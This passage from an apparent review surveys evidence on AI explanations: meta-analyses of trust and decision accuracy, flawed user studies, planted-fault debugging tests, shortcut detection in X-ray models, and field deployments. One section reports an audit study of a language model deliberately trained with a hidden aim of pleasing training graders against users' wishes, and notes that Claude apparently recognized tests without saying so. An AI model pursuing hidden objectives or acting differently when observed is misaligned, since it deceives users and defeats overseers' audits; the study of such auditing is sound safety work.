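|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atf and Lewis | 90 studies | Explainability and trust | Correlation 0.20 (0.17 to 0.22) | 78% |
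| Haag | 7,706 people | Advice with explanations, against advice alone | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |
| Haag | 4,589 people | Advice with explanations, against no help | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 86% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 106 experiments | Team, against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 94% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 106 experiments | Team, against the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 98% |
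| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 451 experiments | Team, against people alone | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) | 93% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 54 experiments | Team, against the better of people or AI alone | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) | 94% |

The correlation between explainability and trust is weak. Differences in one account for only about 4% of the differences in the other (the correlation squared). Given the estimated variation between studies, the true correlation in a new setting could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.38. The correlation does not prove that explanations cause trust, since someone who likes a system may rate everything about it highly. Nor does it show whether the trust was deserved. Atf and Lewis conclude that designers should try to make systems trustworthy rather than increase trust.

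Haag's comparison of advice with and without explanations is the most relevant to the bank's question, because the groups differ only in whether they saw explanations. The average benefit of adding explanations is very small. If officers' accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would raise it by about one point. Most of the improvement over having no help therefore comes from the advice.

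Even that may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from poor randomization or selective reporting. The effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies and only 0.05 in low-risk ones, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Leaving out the high-risk studies lowered the overall result to 0.07, with an interval that just includes zero.

The kind of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but the estimates are too uncertain to rank them. Haag could not test whether faithful explanations worked better than unfaithful ones because most of the studies did not report the necessary measures. The pooled result may therefore include both faithful explanations that helped and unfaithful ones that did harm.

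The two meta-analyses of human-AI teams have conflicting results on explanations. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between teams with and without explanations, and suggested that researchers give explanations less attention. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams had larger gains over people working alone when the AI provided explanations (p = 0.002).

The newer result is suggestive at best. It comes from comparing separate experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better models or easier tasks. The researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they call the analysis exploratory. They report no corresponding link between explanations and whether people working with AI outperform the better of the two alone, which would take more than persuading people to follow the AI. Explanations from generative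 AI may also teach people about the task, which would be useful but different from explaining a model.

Both meta-analyses found that human-AI teams usually do worse than the better partner alone. In the 2024 analysis, teams beat both partners when the people were more accurate than the AI (effect size 0.46), but did worse than the AI when it was more accurate (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time both at identifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People scored 81% alone on the birds and 90% with the AI. On the reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with it.

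If that is correct, people are least able to tell whether an AI's explanation makes sense when they know less than the AI, which is also when they most need help judging its advice.

### Missing comparisons and unrealistic tests

A meta-analysis cannot correct flaws in the design of the experiments it combines. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) examined 607 papers with user studies, nearly five times the 128 that Suh and colleagues found in their keyword search. Most of the studies had no baseline for comparison or no placebo explanations, and did not reflect how real users would work with the system. Many were also hard to reproduce.

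Without a group that sees only the AI's advice, a researcher cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. Without a placebo group, a researcher cannot rule out that the benefit comes from the mere presence of an explanation. *Evaluating Interactive AI (2024)* points out that new technology can itself raise people's expectations, much as patients may improve because they believe in a treatment. If students stand in for loan officers, their performance may be weak evidence of what officers would do.

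In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman also found that 88% of the 220 user studies they reviewed did not justify their sample size. In 68%, the researchers drew conclusions about people or users in general. One such broad claim was enough to put a paper in this group, even if the rest was more careful. Still, most of these papers gave no reason to think their samples could support the claim.

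Unrealistic tests could be dangerous in health care. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* says that most papers on XAI evaluation focus on understanding, trust and performance. Its authors considered 274 papers on healthcare applications in detail. They excluded 39 because the researchers had not evaluated the explanation itself, and another 18 because the participants lacked relevant knowledge. For example, people with no medical training had to predict breast cancer.

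The review also excluded studies with a simulated AI, because real models and explanation methods have limitations that users will face in practice. That rule would exclude the experiments by Buçinca and colleagues and by Baer and colleagues. Simulation is less realistic, but it lets a researcher decide when the AI is wrong and how faithful its explanations are. The field needs both kinds of experiment, because a hospital that tests only its own system may not know whether users trusted an accurate explanation or a misleading one.

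The healthcare review goes further and argues that researchers cannot test explanations against known correct ones here, because an explanation's success depends on its user and context. That is a good argument about usefulness but not about faithfulness, which does not depend on the user.

### When explanations do improve decisions

Explanations can help a lot in particular tasks even if their average effect is small. *JKU VDS Lab's Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes three studies of people using an AI to identify mushrooms, a task in which a mistake can be fatal. Computer scientists and psychologists ran the studies together, one of them at a science and art festival. The researchers found that visual explanations could bring people's trust closer to the level the AI warranted, and so improve their decisions.

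AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a research group's work with specialists on detecting fraud in online shopping and on matching scientific papers with suitable reviewers. Popular general-purpose explanation methods did not improve people's performance on either task. For the matching task, the group then built a tool that highlights similar passages in the submitted paper and the reviewer's profile. According to AIhub, people did better with this tool than with standard explanations or none.

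In several of the successful cases, people could use what they saw to check the answer, by comparing one plate of food with another, looking up a source, or reading two matching passages side by side. This may be why these aids worked better than a list of feature scores, which someone without access to the model cannot verify. The matching tool, however, shows evidence in the documents and does not explain the model.

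Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues cite research by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they had to make their own decision first. Someone who then disagrees with the AI has a reason to examine its explanation. This takes longer, which may be acceptable for a mortgage decision but not in an emergency.

Haag suggests that explanations help when their form suits the task. A counterfactual may help someone explore alternatives but distract someone who has to make a quick yes-or-no choice. In one study of medical images, people performed better and with less mental effort when they saw simple explanations of why the model gave its answer than when they saw more detailed kinds. In an investment task, similar explanations sometimes made decisions worse. Haag's theory could account for both results, but it would be more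 convincing if researchers predicted which explanation would suit a task before running the experiment.

Some experiments may find no benefit from explanations because the task leaves little room for improvement. Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, proposes first calculating the largest possible improvement. Suppose 95 of every 100 loan applicants repay their loans. A bank that approved everyone would be right 95 times. If the best possible use of the application data would raise this to 96, no explanation drawn from those data could add more than one correct decision in 100.

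Hullman also points out that a perfectly rational officer who already had the data and the model's prediction would gain nothing from most explanations, because these are computed from the same information. Real officers overlook things, so an explanation can help by directing their attention. The researcher should therefore also check how much useful information officers currently miss, and compare the measured benefit of explanations with that amount.

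This calculation works only if the score reflects everything the bank cares about. Suppose postcode predicts repayment well, but the bank has decided that using it is unfair. An officer who sees explanation B and overrules the model may approve a few more loans that go unpaid. If the experiment scored only repayment, those loans would count as harm from the explanation, even though the officer had used the explanation to enforce the bank's rule.

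## Whether explanations help find faults in models and code

Engineers often want an explanation because they suspect that a model is faulty. To validate a model this way, a tester assumes that the explanation is accurate and compares it with what the model ought to do. Validating the explanation itself is a different task, in which the tester compares it with the model. According to explanation B, for example, the bank's credit formula relies on postcode. A tester validates B by checking that the formula does rely on postcode, but assumes that B is accurate when using it to conclude that the formula breaks the bank's rules.

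The second job depends on the first, though less so when the explanation looks bad. If B makes the bank suspicious, someone can change the postcode on a few applications and watch the score, so a false suspicion wastes only a little time. If the bank gets explanation A, which attributes the score to income and low debt, nobody has a reason to investigate. A reassuring explanation is evidence of a sound model only if the method would have revealed a fault had there been one. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) proposes testing methods for faithfulness first, then using the results to choose one for debugging.

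### Planted faults

Researchers can measure whether an explanation method reveals faults by deliberately introducing some. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) introduced four kinds of fault into image-recognition networks and compared up to 15 attribution methods.

| Planted fault | What the researchers did | What the heatmaps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | Put every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Importance on the background |
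| Wrong labels | Swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures | Almost the same pattern as with correct labels |
| Damaged weights | Replaced trained weights with random ones, starting at the top layer | No response to the upper layers from several methods, as in earlier randomization tests |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave pictures of clothes to networks trained on other subjects | Often a normal-looking picture, although the ranking of the pixels had mostly changed |

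The first fault gave the best results. The network recognized 97% of the backgrounds with no animal in them, so it had clearly learned to rely on the background. The heatmaps reflected this, but how well depends on the reference they are compared with. Against a reference with all the importance on the background, 13 methods had similarity scores between 0.44 and 0.70, where 1 means identical. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, the two methods that did best in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, scored below 0.1. VarGrad had the highest score, 0.98, against a second reference that took account of each method's own heatmap for the empty background. This reference partly compares a method with itself, so a high score may reflect consistency more than accuracy.

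Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-recognition models. The testers saw pictures, the model's answers and heatmaps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. The median ratings for a sound model were 4, 4 and 3 for the three methods. For a model that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most testers noticed that the heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet some still recommended the model.

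They rejected the models with the other faults more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the answers were wrong, and the heatmaps added little. Adebayo and colleagues point out that most people can recognize dogs, and that testers might pay more attention to explanations in a field they know less about. Explanations are also most needed for finding shortcuts, because a model that relies on a shortcut can give correct answers as long as the shortcut works.

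### Cues that the tester does not suspect

Someone who knows that all the birds in the images have sky behind them will look for the sky in the heatmap, but a hospital may not know what spurious correlation to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) therefore compared testers who knew what to look for with testers who did not.

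The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each set, they added a cue to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. To check whether a network had learned the cue, they added it to images of other classes and counted how often the network's answer switched to the class paired with the cue. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if less than 10%.

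The table shows how closely heatmaps of tagged images matched an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. A high score is a false alarm if the network does not rely on the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty network | Hand X-rays, sound network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
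| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the heatmaps highlighted the tag almost as much when the network ignored it as when the network relied on it. Plain gradients made the network that ignored the tag look slightly more reliant on it. Someone who suspects that a network relies on the tag would learn more by adding the tag to some images and checking whether the predictions change, which is how the researchers told the two kinds of network apart.

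Explanations would be more valuable if they could reveal a cue nobody had thought of, but no heatmap can highlight a tag that is missing from the tester's images. The researchers looked for indirect signs by comparing the heatmaps that faulty and sound networks produced for untagged images. For the hand X-rays, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the four methods, which is weak by the researchers' rule of thumb, so the heatmaps did differ. A hospital could not use this difference, because it would have no sound copy of its network for comparison, and the difference would not show that a tag was the cause.

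All the heatmap methods had trouble with the blurred background, even when the images contained it. Adebayo and colleagues also tried TCAV, which measures how much a network relies on a concept that the user specifies with examples. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms than heatmaps, but it missed the blur. It can only test concepts that someone has thought of. A third method, which lists the training images that most influenced an output, also required the tester to pick an image with the cue in it.

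Finally, 200 people rated dog-recognition models on the same 1-to-5 scale. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only one of the two groups about possible misleading cues.

| Explanation | Sound model, uninformed | Faulty model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Faulty model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
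| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

These median ratings are a little more favourable to explanations than the paper's conclusion that no method worked for uninformed users. Heatmaps and TCAV lowered the faulty model's rating by a point, but only to 3, the middle of the scale, and a hospital needs someone to reject a faulty model. Only informed users with TCAV gave it a median rating below 3. The training images made people equally lukewarm about both models.

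*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a measure that applies to every type of explanation, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had to use one kind of score for heatmaps and statistical tests for the other two methods. A better measure could show that explanations contain more information about such cues than the earlier scores suggested. Showing that testers notice this information would still require an experiment with people.

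False alarms matter as much as missed faults. Suppose 20 of 100 models rely on a hidden cue, and people using heatmaps suspect 12 of those 20 and 32 of the 80 sound models. Of the 56 models they don't suspect, 8 (14%) are faulty, compared with 20% of all the models before anyone looked at a heatmap.

### Shortcuts in chest X-ray models

Explanations have nevertheless helped expose real shortcuts. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported that their models could detect the disease in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) used explanation methods to show that such models relied on image features unrelated to the disease. The models looked accurate but did worse at new hospitals.

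This success does not contradict the planted-cue experiments, because the researchers had other evidence of a fault before they turned to the explanations. According to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where they worked, they suspected shortcuts because there were so few X-rays of the new disease. Many training sets took their COVID-19 images from one source and their other images from another, so a model could get the right answer by recognizing the source. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes how the team built and audited hundreds of models, saw their performance fall on new data, and only then set out to identify the shortcuts. By then they knew there was a fault and roughly what kind, and the explanations helped them locate it.

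The fall in performance was a useful warning, but hospitals may not always get one. DeGrave and colleagues caution that testing a model on data from elsewhere is not enough because a shortcut may also work there. If two hospitals both use a particular scanner for their sickest patients, a model that recognizes the scanner will do well at both.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "detectives", models that each respond to one irrelevant property, such as an image's sharpness. If a detective can separate the COVID-19 images from the others better than chance, that property is a potential shortcut. The detectives found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists had assembled, but none in three collections that medical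 professionals had curated. This test does not rely on explanations of a model, so unfaithful explanations cannot affect its results. However, it shows only that a shortcut is available, and a model trained on the data might not use it. Like TCAV, it can also test only the properties that someone has thought of.

### Grouping failures by their heatmaps

When a network's mistakes are already known, explanations can help engineers sort them. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) introduced HUDD, a method that groups the images a network got wrong by their heatmaps, on the assumption that similar heatmaps indicate a common cause. The researchers developed it with IEE, a maker of car sensors. One of IEE's systems uses a camera to work out where a driver is looking, and safety standards require the company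 to identify the situations in which such a system could fail.

HUDD works as follows.

1. Run the network on test images and collect the ones it gets wrong.
2. Make a heatmap of each failure for every layer of the network. These heatmaps show the importance of the network's internal units as well as of the pixels.
3. Measure the distance between every pair of heatmaps from the same layer, by squaring the differences between corresponding values, adding them up and taking the square root.
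4. Start with each image in its own group and repeatedly merge similar groups. Stop when further splitting would no longer make the groups much more uniform, and keep the layer with the most uniform groups.
5. Have engineers look at a few images from each group and work out what they have in common.
6. Collect new images and select those whose heatmaps are closest to the groups of failures.
7. Label the selected images, duplicate some so that every group is equally large, and retrain the network on them together with the original training data.

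The number of new images for each group in step 6 is

test images × 0.3 × error rate × the group's share of all failures

where 0.3 reflects the budget for labelling. The gaze network had 132,630 test images and an error rate of about 4%, which gives roughly 1,600 images in total. A group with a tenth of the failures would get about 160 of them.

The gaze network's 5,371 failures fell into 16 groups, so an engineer who looked at five images from each would see only 80, or 1.5% of the failures. Across six networks, the proportion ranged from 1.5% to 23%. Some groups had an obvious cause. In one, the driver was looking almost exactly at the boundary between two directions. In another, the driver was looking straight ahead, a direction the network had no category for. More training images would help with the first problem, but the second required a change to the network.

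To check the groups objectively, Fahmy and colleagues used images from a simulator, which records details such as the angle of the head. They listed conditions likely to cause errors, then counted the groups that matched one. Thirteen of 15 groups matched for gaze, 15 of 17 for head position, and 8 of 14 for whether the eyes were open. In several unmatched groups, the images also had a visible feature in common that was not on the list, such as teeth showing.

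HUDD's effect on accuracy is less impressive than it first appears. The table compares HUDD with the better of two simpler procedures, which retrained the network after labelling the same number of randomly chosen images.

| Task | Original accuracy | Random choice | HUDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of gaze | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% |
| Eyes open or closed | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% |
| Position of the head | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% |
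| Points on the face | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% |
| Glasses on a face | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% |

HUDD raised accuracy by as much as 30 percentage points, but it beat random selection by only 0.3 to 2.1 points, so most of the improvement came from having more data. The advantage was consistent, though, and required no extra labelling.

HUDD's heatmaps may not be faithful. HUDD produces them by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the units in each layer. For some layers, the rule counts only positive weights. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2020 that several methods with rules of this kind were insensitive to the weights in a network's upper layers. This matters less for HUDD than it would for an audit, because Fahmy and colleagues checked the groups against the simulator's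 records and the retrained networks against test images. Poor heatmaps would make the groups less uniform and the retraining less effective, and the engineers would see both effects.

Heatmaps may not be necessary if engineers mainly need to know what the images a model fails on have in common. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (2022), a follow-up to HUDD, instead groups failures using only general features of the images, partly because comparing heatmaps takes a lot of computation when a layer has thousands of units.

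### Explanations in programmers' tools

Software engineers also use models to find faults in ordinary code. A defect predictor estimates whether a file or a change is likely to contain a bug, and a vulnerability detector identifies possible security flaws. Telling a programmer only that a long file is "probably faulty" is of little help, because they still have to find the fault.

*A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (Haji Mohammadkhani, Bommi and colleagues, 2023) searched five databases, found 869 papers and kept 24. Eleven concerned defect prediction. Most of the models were simple enough to be partly understood without a separate explanation method. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, appeared in nine papers and single decision trees in seven. LIME was the most common post-hoc method, appearing in four papers. Few papers covered models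 that generate code, and a single paper accounted for three of the four tasks of that kind.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for Machine/Deep Learning-based Software Engineering Research* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) covered 108 papers from 2012 to 2024 on 23 tasks. Defect prediction was still the most studied task (19 papers), followed by vulnerability detection (14), malware and anomaly detection (12) and code understanding (11). About 34% of the papers used ready-made methods such as LIME and SHAP, 23% used interpretable models, 20% drew on expert knowledge and 10% used attention weights. The explanations were numbers, text, highlighted code, rules or, less often, pictures.

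Both reviews found that evaluation was weak. According to Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues, many researchers presented a visualization with no evidence of its quality. The review concluded that explanations had been helpful, but it based this on what the original researchers said about their work. In one of the 24 papers, researchers asked 50 software practitioners which methods they preferred. LIME came first, but a preference doesn't show whether LIME explained the models correctly.

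Cao and colleagues report that about 60% of the papers they reviewed did not compare their method with any other. Nearly a third relied entirely on anecdotes or user studies, and 43 papers had quantitative tests. Researchers had created 28.7% of the test datasets themselves and often did not share them. Among the papers listed under the review's main metrics, 20 measured coherence (plausibility) and only 8 measured correctness (faithfulness). One of the correctness metrics measures only how much different explanation methods agree.

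The emphasis on coherence is easier to defend here than in lending. Researchers often test an explanation of a vulnerability warning by checking whether it highlights the lines that programmers later fixed. This doesn't show why the model raised the warning, but a programmer who wants to repair the code cares more about where the flaw is. Some of the "explanations" in the review come from a second model that names the type of vulnerability, or from a program that retrieves similar problems from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. These explain the bug rather than the model, and the programmer can check them by reading the code.

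The detector's developers also need a faithful explanation. Suppose a detector has learned that files by a certain programmer tend to contain flaws. Even if a second model correctly described a flaw in one of these files, the developers would not learn that the detector will miss the same flaw in anyone else's work. Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues describe a more revealing method, SIVAND, which deletes pieces of a program as long as the model's output stays the same. Anyone can run the model on the remaining fragment to confirm that it is enough to produce the output. SIVAND's developers concluded from such fragments that the models relied on very few features of the code and that small changes could easily mislead them.

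### Audits of language models with hidden aims

Planted faults are also useful for testing audits of language models. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden aim of doing whatever it believed the automatic graders used in training would score highly, even when users would not want it. Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three discovered the aim. Their techniques included searching the training data, asking the model questions designed to reveal the aim, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal signals into components that people can try to interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the aim.

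Access seems to have helped, but four teams are too few to measure by how much. The experiment also cannot separate the benefit of internal signals from that of the training data, because the successful teams had both. A team that found revealing documents in the data might not have needed to look inside the network. This matters to a company deciding whether to give an outside auditor access to the training data, the network's internals, or both.

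The result is more convincing than most evidence from internal signals because the researchers knew the right answer. Anthropic's tool for translating internal signals into words suggested that Claude often recognized tests without mentioning it, but nobody had an independent record of what the model had recognized. *AuditBench* (2026) also uses known answers, evaluating auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours. Success on such models may not carry over to ordinary ones, since an aim deliberately trained into a model could leave clearer traces than one that arises by accident.

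### Checking the product directly

People may not need to know how a model produced its output if they can check the output itself. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a joint project with the company Theorem.

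РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes how Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes but can never cover every input. Claude turned the tests into precise mathematical statements, then proved that 239 entry points to the libraries would not lead to a crash under stated conditions. A separate program called Rocq checked that the proofs matched the statements. Where Claude found a bug, it corrected the code and wrote a new proof.

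Ordinary testing had missed some of the bugs for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. A defect predictor might have marked the file as risky, and a faithful explanation might have shown that the prediction was based on the file's length or history of changes. Neither the prediction nor the explanation would have established that the bug existed, or that the corrected code was free of it.

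The proof also removes the need to trust Claude's account of its own reasoning, because Rocq would have rejected a mistaken proof however persuasively Claude described it. People still have to check that the mathematical statement expresses what they want, since a correct proof of the wrong property doesn't protect them. РБК-Украина reports that the guarantees apply only to the properties, inputs and assumptions in each proof. It also says the project covered programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for one type of processor and running in a simplified model of the Linux operating system.

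Verification of this kind used to take too much work for most software. Anthropic gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. As verification takes less work, explanations of why a model considers code safe will matter less wherever someone can prove it safe.

The bank could use the same approach for part of its problem. "Changing the postcode never changes the score" is a precise statement, and a single counterexample would disprove it for the credit formula. A hospital would find it much harder to specify what it wants from an X-ray model. To express "the diagnosis depends only on signs of disease" mathematically, someone would have to define those signs for every possible image, and the hospital would have little need for the model if anyone could do that.

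## Explanations in working systems and in law

Organizations that use AI may handle explanations quite differently from researchers. Evidence about their practices comes from interviews, a small survey and a few reports on working systems, and is much more limited than the evidence from laboratories. These practices matter to regulators because a legal right to an explanation has little value if companies have no reliable explanation to give.

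### What companies did in 2019

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reported on interviews with about fifty people from about thirty organizations. Around twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. They hoped explanations would help them learn why a model did badly on certain inputs, notice when incoming data had changed, give customers reasons and pass internal audits.

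The other thirty or so described more limited uses of explanations in practice at their organizations. Engineers were the most common readers, and they mainly used explanations to check their own models before release. Of the eight uses that Bhatt and colleagues describe in detail, five had engineers as the readers, and the other three had loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators. The people whose loans, premiums or posts were at stake did not read the explanations in any of the eight.

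In a case much like that of the bank in the credit example, a company used Shapley values to help lenders explain their credit models. Before a model went into use, risk analysts reviewed its explanations to check whether the model relied on the same features as a person would. Loan officers could also see the explanations, and customer support staff could use them to answer questions, but applicants could not see them. The company had also compared Shapley values with LIME and found that LIME's explanations did not match human intuition.

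The analysts' review and the comparison with LIME both tested plausibility. The review would reveal a model's reliance on postcode only if the explanations were faithful, and a company that avoids methods with surprising results may avoid the faithful ones. A better reason to be wary of LIME, which Bhatt and colleagues mention, is that its explanations can vary with the randomly altered copies of the input it generates.

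For the three uses outside engineering, the organizations judged explanations by completeness, which here means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. Explanation A would pass this test if it attributed 0.2 to income and 0.6 to low debt, because these add up to the required 0.8, even though the credit formula does not use debt.

The lenders' staff saw each feature's contribution as a percentage. For the applicant who scored 0.9 against a baseline of zero, postcode would get 75% and income 25%. The percentages would be the same if postcode added only 0.06 to the score and income 0.02. An officer who saw only the percentages could not tell whether postcode had decided the case or hardly mattered.

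The interviews suggest several reasons why organizations did not show explanations to the public. Experts often disagreed with the explanations, so some organizations had a person check them first. Some explanations could also help an outsider work out private details from the training data.

Other explanations took too long to compute. One insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but could not calculate this quickly enough. When it let the calculation finish, it found a second problem that a faster computer would not have solved, which was that many of the most influential customers were outliers who affected everyone's premium but were unlike other customers.

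Even engineers found some explanations hard to use at scale. At another company, which analysed videos of drivers' faces, engineers learned from heatmaps that a model for detecting raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile. But they could not inspect heatmaps for 100 million video frames, and averaging the heatmaps produced a meaningless image. The company considered grouping the heatmaps, as HUDD does with a network's failures. It also trained a separate model for each sign of drowsiness, such as closed eyes or yawning, and combined the results with a simple model. People could follow this last step directly, but the separate models remained black boxes.

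These interviews are now mainly of historical interest, since they took place before language models became common in business. The organizations interviewed were probably not typical even in 2019. Most of those that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they may have been more interested in explanations than other organizations.

### A survey of 34 users

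More recently, Moshkovitz and colleagues counted user studies in conference papers and surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc explanation methods. Each respondent described one recent project and could choose more than one answer to a question.

| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 18 | 52.9% |
| Chose a method because it was popular | 16 | 47.1% |
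| Chose a method because rigorous research supported it | 10 | 29.4% |
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 15 | 44.1% |
| Used a quantitative metric | 12 | 35.3% |
| Did not test whether explanations were correct | 8 | 23.5% |
| Did not know how to check the quality of explanations | 15 | 44.1% |
| Found explanations moderately or significantly helpful | 26 | 76.5% |

Five of the eight people who did not test their explanations assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Even the most common check, comparing explanations with expert knowledge, tests plausibility rather than correctness.

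Of the 34 people, 26 found explanations helpful and 15 did not know how to check them, so at least seven gave both answers. They may still have been right that explanations helped. An engineer who sees an odd feature in an explanation can investigate it in the data and learn something useful, even if the explanation was partly wrong. But 20 of the 34 also wanted to increase trust, so some of them could honestly have called an explanation helpful because it increased trust, even if it was unfaithful.

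The survey is better evidence about universities than about companies, because 24 of the 34 respondents were academics and only six worked in industry. The sample is also small, so even if it had been random, the 95% confidence interval for the share who found explanations helpful would be about 60% to 88%. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who like explanations may have been more willing to take part. They also cite research by Kaur and colleagues in which practitioners were sometimes enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

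Nine other respondents had used only interpretable models. Seven said the models had helped significantly, and two said moderately. This group is too small for a reliable comparison, but its members had an easier job because they could read the model itself instead of having to check a separate explanation.

Ten of the 34 respondents intended their explanations for non-experts, and 17 for experts in fields other than machine learning. That is a wider audience than Bhatt and colleagues found, although the survey did not establish whether those people read the explanations. Fifteen respondents had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to users, and 13 had trouble fitting explanation methods into their existing work.

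### A security tool that analysts rarely opened

Records of how people use a tool are more reliable than their own accounts of using it. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team from Sandia National Laboratories added explanations to software used by eleven security analysts at a large company. A model classified files, such as PDFs, as malicious or benign. The analysts reviewed the resulting alerts and escalated the serious ones for further investigation.

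The new tool used TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees. It displayed the ten features that had most influenced the model's answer, with red bars for those that suggested an attack and green bars for those that suggested a harmless file. The researchers expected this to make skeptical analysts more confident in the model and to speed up their work.

To avoid interrupting the analysts, the researchers changed the software to record clicks and cursor movements. They collected data for 36 days before introducing the tool and 43 days afterwards. The model triggered 2,834 alerts in that time, and the analysts escalated 17 of them. They opened an older display of explanations in two of the nine cases they escalated in the first period, and the new display in two of the eight they escalated in the second.

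The tool was easy to miss because it was in a collapsible menu in a separate program. Some analysts said they did not use it because they had not attended the one-day training. Nyre-Yu and colleagues concluded that they themselves had also misunderstood the analysts' task. The analysts needed to know whether a file was dangerous, and they could find out by looking at the file and several other sources. Studying the reasoning of one detector, which other detectors often contradicted, was a slow way to decide.

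The explanations were also hard to check. An analyst might read that a feature called "pdf text keyword view" had raised the score, but the tool did not show which part of the PDF was responsible. Earlier experiments suggest that people benefit most from an explanation when they can compare it with the case they are judging, but these analysts had to open another program to do so.

Morris (2022) wrote in slides for a conference talk that the team considered the deployment a failure because the analysts did not use the tool. The records support this conclusion for the escalated cases, but they are too limited to support several others. Nyre-Yu and colleagues write that the explanations did not improve the accuracy of analysts' decisions, but they recorded whether analysts agreed with the model, not whether the analysts were right. Only two cases in each period involved an explanation. Those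 cases stayed open an average of 85 minutes before the change and 724 minutes after it, but one case that lasted almost a day accounts for most of the difference.

The evidence about trust is weaker still, because only one of the eleven analysts completed the questionnaire. *Considerations for Deploying xAI Tools in the Wild* (2021), an earlier paper by the same team, nevertheless states in its abstract that the tools increased trust. By 2022 the team wrote instead that the tools were intended to increase trust.

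*XAIR* cites the study as an example of deployment difficulties and says the explanations took too long to generate, which Nyre-Yu and colleagues do not report. They measured how long cases stayed open, and wrote that understanding the model's reasoning would take analysts' time. Slow computation was a problem for the insurer in the interviews by Bhatt and colleagues. The mistake could matter to a developer who relied on the metareview, because faster explanations would not have helped analysts who never opened the menu.

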